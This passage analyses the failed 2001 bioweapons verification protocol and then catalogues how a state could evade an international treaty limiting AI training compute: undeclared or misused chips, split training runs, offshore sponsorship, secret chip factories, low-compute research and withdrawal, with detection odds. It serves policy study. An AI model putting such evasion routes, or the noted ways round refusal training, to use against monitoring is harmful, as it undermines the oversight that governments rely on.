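Most of the other negotiators disagreed with Mahley. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just supported Tóth's text as the basis for a decision, either individually or through groups such as the European Union. Before the announcement, the Arms Control Association published an article warning that rejection would be "a stunning mistake". James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, told a congressional hearing that the draft had clear imperfections, but that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it (USINFO, 2001).

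Leonard and Mahley could agree about every flaw in the draft and still reach opposite conclusions, because Mahley judged the protocol against the best scheme available to a determined evader, while Leonard compared having the protocol with not having it.

Invented numbers can illustrate how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose that without a protocol, intelligence agencies have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme within ten years. With one, the chance rises to 21 per cent for a careful evader that avoids declared sites, and to 40 per cent for an evader that has to use them. If three quarters of evaders are careful, the average chance is about 26 per cent. The protocol achieves almost nothing by Mahley's comparison, but by Leonard's it makes detection more likely by over a quarter.

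The score for the evader's best scheme shows how far a country can rely on the protocol. Because that score is 21 per cent, no government should cut its vaccine stocks or intelligence work when inspectors find nothing. But the score alone does not show that a country should refuse to join, since a careful evader can use the same scheme without a protocol. Harold Brown made a similar point in the 1970s when he said that whether verification was "adequate" depended on the alternative.

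Comparing outcomes with and without the protocol is the right way to decide whether to join, but it involves more guesswork. Analysts have to estimate how many evaders are careless or constrained, then subtract the harm to biodefence and industry. They also have to consider false confidence. If clean inspection reports led governments to relax, and the chance of exposing a careful evader fell to 12 per cent, the average in the example would drop to 19 per cent, slightly worse than with no protocol.

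Mahley considered the draft's benefits and concluded that they did not outweigh its risks. The weakness in his reasoning is that he measured the benefits almost entirely by how the draft would perform against the evader's best scheme. An analyst who puts the benefits close to zero has reason to reject the draft over even a modest risk to company secrets. In his speech, Mahley gave little weight to what the protocol might do against a state that had few suitable sites, was poorly organised or was unsure whether to start a programme.

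Leonard's side also had a difficulty, because it was unclear what would follow if the draft was rejected. Mahley pointed out to reporters that day that the ban in the convention, which had 143 parties according to USINFO (2001), remained in force, and he promised to explore other approaches. The Stimson Center's experts thought a stronger agreement was technically possible, and anyone who expected one to follow had a reason to reject a weak draft even if it was better than nothing. The draft might also have failed without the American decision, because some delegations wanted existing controls on biotechnology exports dissolved once the protocol took effect, which the United States would never have accepted.

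No stronger agreement followed. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes the discussion of verification since 2001 as largely stagnant. In hindsight, Leonard's comparison was closer to the actual choice, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2001.

### The working group and the AI proposal

In 2022, the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention and put compliance and verification on its agenda. The group works by consensus, so any one party can block its report.

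In September 2025, President Trump surprised the other parties by announcing at the United Nations that his administration would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. A month later, the United States (2025) described the plan more broadly as a "suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation.

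The United States never provided the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a first-hand account from a long-time observer of the talks, found that the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session and held a lunchtime event instead. The first question on the event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the official who accused China of a secret nuclear test two months later, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", without explaining how.

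AI could help with one of the problems Mahley described, the large number of facilities, by comparing far more publications, trade records and declarations than human analysts can. People would still have to check the leads it produced, and the convention has no inspectors to do this. If a system screened 20,000 facilities and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce about 200 false leads, perhaps alongside one or two real programmes. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system also cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to.

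The working group has been negotiating something more modest. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus in February that the parties' 2027 review conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to concentrate on the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some wanted to include the promise of peaceful cooperation in biology. Delegates also disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

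By late August, the working group had agreed on 93.5 per cent of its report's text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the group was to a result, because the agreement is provisional until it adopts the whole report, and some of the hardest disputes remain. CBW Events' accounts of the two sessions mention no American proposal for an AI verification system. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

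The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if delegates adopt the report, it will create another forum for discussing verification rather than the declarations, visits and investigations in Tóth's 2001 draft.

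## A catalogue of routes around an international AI agreement

No international agreement to limit AI development exists yet, so an analysis of how a state might evade one has to start from published drafts. Like the biological weapons protocol, such an agreement would cover equipment with many lawful uses. But under some proposals, inspectors would also have a number to check, the amount of computing that goes into an AI system.

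### What an agreement would forbid

Developers train an AI system by performing a vast number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, on specialised chips. More FLOP usually means a more capable system. One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty from MIRI, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The main rules are:

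- Nobody may train a new system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing one.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards.
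- Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

The ban is strict enough to rule out a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised work above the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a violation was for, whereas inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention often do.

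Other proposals set looser limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four set a ban, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The other four describe ways to verify an agreement but don't specify a limit.

The limit determines how much an evader has to hide. By Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so a training run of *C* FLOP on *N* chips takes roughly

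time in seconds = C ÷ (N × 10¹⁵)

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

A lower limit leaves a wider safety margin, but it also makes violations smaller and harder to find. An evader could exceed the strictest limit in less than two weeks with 1,000 hidden chips, but would need 100,000 to exceed the loosest in four months.

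### Seven classes of route

An evader needs chips, a building with enough power, skilled people, algorithms and data, and time. It can partly substitute one for another, for example by running fewer chips for longer or finding an algorithm that needs less computing. Scher and Thiergart assume that the evader is a state willing to spend billions of dollars. They want verification to make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would.

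| Route | What the evader must hide | Who might notice | Main cost to the evader | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declaring some chips | The chips, their building and its power supply | Chip sellers, satellite analysts, informants | Running a secret site while the chips age | Chip accounting and challenge inspections |
| Using declared chips for forbidden work | What the chips are computing | Inspectors at the site | Lawful work the chips could have done | Logs of chip use, checked by repeating some of the work |
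| Splitting the work into small pieces | The connection between the pieces | Network monitors, inspectors at small sites | Slower training and more sites to keep secret | Tracking individual chips and limiting data flow between them |
| Moving the work to a non-party or private firm | Who is behind the work | Computing companies, banks, customs officers | Less control over the result | Export controls and identity checks on customers |
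| Making chips in secret | A factory and its suppliers | Equipment makers, satellite analysts | A large, specialised factory | Tracking chip-making machines |
| Doing research that needs little computing | What a few people are working on | Colleagues, auditors, informants | Few chances to test ideas at full scale | Interviews, auditors and checks for unapproved methods |
| Preparing lawfully and then leaving | Only the intention to leave | Every party, once the state acts | Sanctions or military action | Limits on capacity and a response planned in advance |

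Under the credibility test for nuclear schemes, a scheme had to be feasible and worth the trouble. The second condition is unusually hard to apply to AI. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that agreed with them would see no gain in secretly racing to build it. But Scher and Thiergart note that the developer would receive most of the benefits while all of humanity shared the risk. A government that thinks the risk is small may therefore want to cheat, and another may want only a system somewhat better than its rivals'.

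### Hidden, misused and scattered chips

Any state that already has chips its rivals cannot account for could leave them out of its initial declaration. The draft makes this riskier by treating an undeclared group of more than 16 H100-equivalents as a violation, whatever the chips are used for. Under START's rules on mobile missiles, a single missile in the wrong place was likewise a violation. The draft also forbids parties to conceal anything from each other's satellites.

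Undeclared chips pass both parts of the credibility test, and the agreement's challenge inspections are a limited safeguard against them. A state has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 inspections a year, though an evader might use some of these up with decoys. As the draft stands, however, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory, because the Executive Council must approve every inspection by consensus and they are its first two members. These are the two countries most able to run a large covert AI project, and they would then have to rely on intelligence about each other. An evader could mislead that intelligence effort by disguising a data centre as another heavy user of electricity.

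Inspectors know where declared chips are, but the same chips can train a new AI system or run an existing one, and the draft allows running existing systems. Operators would therefore log what their chips do. Inspectors would rerun some of the logged work on computers both sides trust, and operators would have to show that too little unexplained chip time remained for a banned training run.

Inspectors may have to account for nearly all of a data centre's computation to rule out a violation. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If inspectors account for 99 per cent of that, the remaining 1 per cent is still about three times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to account for about 99.7 per cent, or about 97 per cent if the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP. These percentages may be higher than necessary, because unexplained time may come in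 scattered fragments that are useless for training.

Inspectors could also restrict how fast groups of chips exchange data. Large training runs need much faster connections than existing systems need to answer users, so a speed limit can block training while leaving those systems usable. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a reliable last resort and conclude that monitoring declared chips is solvable. Their conclusion is technically correct, but shutdown also removes the lawful use of AI that gives countries a reason to join.

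An evader would probably choose a military or intelligence data centre, because the draft lets sensitive sites restrict foreign inspectors more and rely more on automatic equipment, which the evader could try to tamper with. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, so until then misuse of declared chips also passes the test.

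Splitting the work across several sites can make either route harder to detect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the work by Scher and Thiergart warns that monitoring only large data centres encourages evaders to spread training across smaller ones. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 sites of 5,000 H100s replace one site of 100,000. They argue that a state could easily afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 per cent. Google has already trained models across several data centres, but it used its own fast network, so its experience is stronger evidence that splitting can work than that it could be done cheaply in secret.

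Splitting also gives the monitor more sites to find. If each of 20 sites has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64 per cent. An evader that faces a 50 per cent risk with one large site lowers its risk by splitting it into 20 only if the risk at each small site is below about 3.4 per cent. The risk is higher if one discovery leads inspectors to the other sites.

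The draft counts chips as one group if they share a building, a fast connection or a task. This rule matters because a group of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ban's threshold, but several such groups working together could reach it much sooner. Splitting chips into small groups is a credible route for a state that already has enough hidden chips, but it does not help a state obtain them.

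### Work done abroad and secret factories

A state could sponsor forbidden training in a country outside the agreement, or through a private firm, and deny any connection. The draft makes each party responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction and presumes that parties will refuse to export AI chips to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent computing in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the chips. Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would require computing companies to check who their customers are.

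This route is feasible only if a country with enough chips stays outside the agreement or a firm escapes its own government's supervision. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. The value to a sponsor is less certain, because the host would control the chips and could keep or copy the result. The route is therefore most credible for a state with a close ally outside the agreement. For other states, the larger danger is that a country outside the agreement develops AI for itself. This would not be evasion, because that country never accepted the agreement's limits.

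Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a wholly secret factory for high-end AI chips, and that this will probably remain true for some years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and fewer than 20 factories can produce high-end AI chips. Even if simpler factories became sufficient, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a factory to be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

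For a state with a domestic chip industry, most obviously China, it is easier to under-report what a declared factory makes. The draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, so this route depends on how well they can count the output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also mentions older chips as a way around customs records. These chips need more electricity for the same work, so they make a hidden site larger.

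### Research that needs little computing

An evader can also try to reduce the computing it needs. Historically, better algorithms have cut the FLOP needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year. If secret research kept up that pace, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A system that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began would then need only 10²², the level below which the draft requires no report. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

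A small secret team would probably be slower, since the historical rate reflects the work of a large, open field. At a third of the pace, the same improvement would take more than 12 years. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. Early research cited by MIRI's team suggests that researchers developed about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so limits on chips would not have stopped them.

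The draft therefore relies on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. This is manageable for a few hundred people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and any of them might contribute to a new approach. Monitoring researchers also reveals less as AI systems do more of the research.

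Inspectors could also notice a secret discovery when it is used in a large training run. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest forbidden research. An evader could avoid this check by testing new methods only in smaller runs or on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. This route meets the test's feasibility condition more easily than any other, but its reward is the least predictable because a government cannot know in advance whether its researchers will find anything.

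### Preparing lawfully and then leaving

A party could build data centres and train engineers without breaking any rule, then leave the agreement and use both. Inspectors would have no violation to report during the preparation. Planners worried about similar behaviour with stored missiles and with chemical plants that could quickly start producing weapons.

The draft requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A state that intends to race ahead has little reason to comply. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three hours and reach 10²⁷ in four months. North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that the threat of sanctions may not be enough to keep a state in an agreement.

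Scher and colleagues discuss stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or design new chips to stop working unless several countries renewed their licences. Parties could also keep important data centres in third countries. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them might delay a state that left the agreement by a decade or more, but everyone would also lose the chips' lawful uses.

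Leaving the agreement is plainly feasible, and it is worthwhile if the state expects to finish before others can stop it. Better detection helps only by giving the other parties a little more warning. The draft relies mainly on the threat of a response, which could include cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. Iklé's objection is especially strong here, because the other parties would have to be willing to attack a major power within days or weeks.

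### How the published lists compare

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to verify an agreement and pair each with an evasion. An evader might put a data centre underground to avoid satellites, or use shell companies to avoid financial checks. Each evasion defeats one method, which is much easier than defeating all ten. An underground data centre still needs chips, electricity and staff. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods, but they do not test any single evasion scheme against all ten. They propose such exercises as future work, along with research on how to respond to violations.

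Harack and colleagues start instead from five families of agreement and ask which ones states could verify. They allow for evasion by assuming that split training costs little extra and that algorithms may improve rapidly, which makes their conclusions about declared data centres more robust. They place less weight on methods that a state can use without the other side's help, because these reveal little about what a computer is doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose layers of verification, some using equipment on or near the chips and others using people, such as whistleblowers.

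Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two contain no measure for finding hidden facilities, and only the two from MIRI's researchers would monitor where AI researchers work. Research that uses little computing is therefore among the most feasible and least covered routes. Koopmanschap and Barten study only control of AI chips, so they do not fill this gap. They treat better algorithms as a reason to lower the FLOP limit, and their analysis stops once a violation is detected.

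The clearest disagreement is about whether monitors should look for hidden data centres or keep track of chips. Wasil and colleagues are fairly hopeful about searching, because large data centres give off heat that is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart think an agreement is unlikely to rely mainly on searching. They expect that a state could hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They prefer tracking chips, which also spares inspectors from visiting thousands of data centres that do no AI work.

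Koopmanschap and Barten also see limits to searching. They estimate that monitors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to conceal them, but could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The first estimate relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They conclude that an agreement is likely to fail first at finding hidden chips, because inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about.

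The two positions are compatible because they mostly concern different chips. Tracking is the stronger method for chips made after an agreement begins, since inspectors can follow each one from the factory. Like the factory monitoring at Votkinsk, it is much weaker for older stocks, so monitors have to search for those or rely on informants. Every untracked chip sold before an agreement adds to the number they may have to find this way.

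## How large a covert AI project could be and how it might be found

The size of a covert AI project on undeclared chips is limited by how many chips monitors fail to count. A MIRI researcher guessed that this number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A project with 10,000 could fit in one building, but one with 500,000 would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

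### What the hidden chips could do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a real training run typically achieves only about 40 per cent of that because the chips spend much of their time moving data. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so for *N* chips

FLOP in a year ≈ N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷

MIRI's draft treaty counts all 10¹⁵ operations as useful, which makes its training times two and a half times shorter than these:

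| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to pass 10²² FLOP | Time to pass 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | Interruptions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 42 minutes | 3 days | 13–20 MW | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 130–200 MW | 47 |
| 500,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 50 seconds | 83 minutes | 650–1,000 MW | 240 |

The lower power figures follow Scher and Thiergart, who estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The higher ones come from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which allows more for network equipment and denser hardware. The paper also describes how often large training runs break down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. The last column is based on the assumption that interruptions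 increase in proportion to the number of chips.

By the same formula, Meta's run used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a hidden project with 10,000 chips could match in three months. Frontier training now takes more compute. Teague and colleagues treat 100,000 H100-equivalents as frontier scale, which would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. A run of that size would take the smallest project in the table two and a half years and the largest 18 days. Leading developers seldom publish their totals, so their biggest runs may be larger.

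A covert project needs at least enough technicians to handle repairs. If each interruption takes two hours of a technician's time, a project with 10,000 chips would need about 10 hours of repair work a day, and one with 500,000 would need about 480 hours, or 60 eight-hour shifts. Both would also need researchers, guards and power engineers. As a rough guess, the smaller project might manage with 100 people and the larger with 1,000.

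### What might expose it

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because analysts can recognise the cooling equipment. All three projects in the table use more than that, but the equipment is a much less reliable sign if the site is underground or disguised.

The electricity supply is another clue, but an ambiguous one. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so a load of that size is not suspicious in itself. A state might also avoid the public grid. For example, the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, which would be enough for 100,000 chips.

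A covert data centre may be easier to notice while it is being built than once it is running. Teague and colleagues found this for data centres on the seabed, which some people have suggested as hiding places. Heat from a working site would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones might pick up a sound without showing what made it. But to build the site, the evader would need large pressure vessels, which shipyards in only about 14 to 17 countries are known to be able to make, and ships that can lay power cables, of which the world has perhaps 20 to 30.

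The underwater site would be hard to run because technicians often fix training clusters by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable end, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. In its underwater trial, Microsoft left failed servers switched off until it raised the capsule after two years. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could overcome these problems at great cost, but would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building.

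Purchases also leave records. A data centre needs many specialised parts besides AI chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends examining suppliers' documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of these chips in about six months, and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Investigators can therefore find even small purchases, but these amounts are tiny compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

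The people involved may be the greatest risk to the evader. Scher and Thiergart consider spies, whistleblowers and interviews highly feasible sources that monitors could use within a year. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists leaks among the common objections to the idea that anyone could develop very powerful AI in secret, since the risk rises with the number of people who know. If each person has an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of exposing the project, the chance of a leak each year is 63 per cent with a staff of 1,000 and about 10 per cent with a staff of 100.

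### How good the detection estimates are

The most specific published estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly and let each other monitor their data centres. *AI 2040* estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China's diversion and the United States' monitoring are both competent.

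Those percentages of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May 2026 come to 20,000 to 280,000, well within MIRI's range. Far more chips are expected by 2029 in the scenario, so the hidden stock could be larger too. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, readers cited a median of 1.5 million, and a member of the project explained that this did not yet account for detection. According to the post itself, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

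Other figures sound more reassuring. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports that monitors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare. This second figure describes where chips are before anyone has a reason to hide them, so it doesn't estimate how many hidden chips monitors would find.

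Researchers using public sources have found far less. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 78 per cent of the world's chips to their owners but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments would also have inspectors, customer records and spies. But the 98.5 per cent figure is a forecast of how well those extra methods would work, and no country has tried them on this scale.

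Chip smuggling into China provides some real evidence. Indictments and news investigations account for only about 45 per cent of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Investigators often learned of even those chips after they had moved, and knowing that a chip entered China does not reveal which building it is in.

To judge a project that lasts for years, the monitor needs a yearly detection probability, and none of these figures is one. A project with a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden for a decade. If the yearly chance of discovery is 20 per cent, that falls to 11 per cent. There is no record of covert AI projects from which to tell which yearly rate is more realistic.

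### Why a harmless stock may not stay harmless

Nuclear tests have become easier to detect since 1960, because seismic networks have improved while a one-kiloton test still produces much the same seismic waves. Researchers, however, keep finding ways to get the same AI result with less computing, which makes a covert AI project easier to hide over time.

Suppose that a dangerous system would need *R* FLOP when an agreement begins, that a hidden project can perform *C* FLOP a year, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by *g* each year. A single year of the project's computing will be enough after

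t = ln(R ÷ C) ÷ ln g

years. Nobody knows *R*. If it were 10²⁹ FLOP, the smallest project would need about 800 years without better algorithms. With them, the wait is much shorter:

| H100-equivalents | At a third of the historical pace | At the historical pace of threefold a year | At tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 12 years | 4 years | 2 years |
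| 500,000 | 8 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |

If algorithms improve at their historical pace, having 50 times as many chips brings the date forward by only about three and a half years. How fast algorithms improve can therefore matter more than how many chips the evader hid.

MIRI hopes that the hidden stock of chips will become less dangerous as the chips break down. If half of them failed every three years, the project's raw capacity would shrink by about 21 per cent a year. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, their historical pace, the project's effective capacity would still grow about 2.4 times a year. Even at a third of that pace, with algorithms improving by about 44 per cent a year, effective capacity would grow by about 14 per cent a year.

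Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure cannot replace *g* in the formula because it is based on the price of using AI systems, which also falls when chips get cheaper or when developers spend more on training to make a system cheaper to run. Cheaper use still helps an evader by letting it run more AI systems, including ones that do research, on its hidden chips.

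### Watching the researchers

Chip controls cannot stop algorithms from improving, so MIRI's draft also relies on monitoring researchers. The MIRI researcher guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. By the table's figures, that slowdown would delay the smallest project by 12 years and the largest by about five.

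The same researcher assumed that people still do most AI research, and warned that verification would be harder if AI systems took over that work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that the company has since warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

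Anthropic's estimate does not show that an evader could do without leading researchers. The company based it on ratings by its own models, people supervised the work, and Claude had the resources of a large laboratory. But the share rose from almost nothing in six months, and an agreement would have to last for years. Watching 500 people is therefore reasonable at the start of an agreement but unreliable later.

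Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly accelerate even if hardware stayed constant. In that case, the table's last column might be too slow. Automation would also reduce the number of possible informants. The AI Futures Project makes this point about companies in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which guesses that companies already announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it.

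AI systems that do research need chips, however, so a covert project would have to divide its hidden chips between running these systems and training new ones. It could avoid this by running them on declared chips, since MIRI's draft allows the use of existing AI systems. Inspectors would then have to check what those systems were working on. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. But MIRI cautions that no defence yet stops a determined attacker who has a copy of the system from getting round such training.

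Much research also needs little computing. In an early study that MIRI cites, the experiments behind about two thirds of the recent innovations used less than 10²² FLOP. The study has many caveats, including that it does not cover the larger training runs researchers often need to confirm that a new method works at scale. The need for those runs would hold back a small team with only a few chips, but a project with 10,000 hidden chips could perform 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes.

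A reader claimed in a discussion of *AI 2040* that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This could be true even if most discoveries take little computing to make, because some methods save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the smallest covert projects would gain less from new methods than the table suggests.

### Whether a hidden project would fall behind

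Supporters of Plan A accept that some chips will escape. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state secretly using 1.5 per cent of its computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Such a delay depends heavily on research being slow. The visible 98.5 per cent is about 66 times as large as the hidden part. By a simple calculation, better algorithms would close that gap in about 11 years at a third of the historical pace of progress, but in less than four at the full pace.

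Plan A restricts algorithmic progress but lets the number of monitored chips grow. A member of the project explained in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing capacity does not. The monitored projects would also keep advancing, so a hidden project would have to improve faster than they do to catch up. Under the halt that MIRI proposes, other projects would stop advancing, and the same hidden stock of chips could eventually produce the world's most capable system.

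Both approaches have a drawback. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls its growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because countries could quickly use them to race ahead if the agreement collapsed. A halt carries less of this risk but gives a successful evader a larger reward.

Sceptics think both plans could fail if somebody discovers a far more efficient algorithm. One reader of *AI 2040* expected researchers to find and publish a method that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearance, as they do with nuclear weapons, and to put American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn of the method and could secretly use it. The AI Futures Project objected that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the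 risks.

The replies show that secrecy has problems of its own, but they do not remove the danger. If a few dozen chips were enough, neither chip tracking nor satellites would reliably find them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous system, an agreement between countries that do not trust each other becomes impossible. It treats this as a reason to finish the agreement's work within a few decades. MIRI answers that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would support much more intrusive checks.

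*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that more intrusive checks may not settle whether a country is hiding a project. Every measure that gives the monitor more assurance may also reveal valuable secrets. Better AI tools for analysing inspection data would help the monitor find hidden projects, but also infer things it has no right to know. The inspected country then has reason to limit access, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspection. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a test ban and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

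### An official project that imitates a covert one

A long halt would also leave governments unsure what a hidden project could have achieved. Some people have suggested to MIRI that the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they think an evader might have. The authorities would use its progress to judge how dangerous a covert project could be and when to tighten the rules.

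The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about the idea. Sometimes it seems similar to the tests in which security specialists attack their own systems. At other times, the researcher thinks it means that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the authorities would be building the technology they had agreed to prevent. The researcher argues that if they could do this safely, a halt would probably be unnecessary. The researcher leaves the decision to the negotiators.

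The project would also depend on a guess about how many chips the evader has. If the authorities used 10,000 chips and the evader had 500,000, they could be about three and a half years behind it at the historical rate of progress, and might conclude that the danger was still distant. Using 500,000 would avoid that mistake but create a much more capable system. In either case, a leak could give a real evader the methods it lacked.

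A more limited version would measure only how much new algorithms reduce the computing needed to train small, harmless systems. The authorities could use the results to update *g* without building anything near the dangerous level. They would learn less about what a covert project could do at full scale, because some methods work differently in large training runs. They would also still have to keep the most efficient methods secret.
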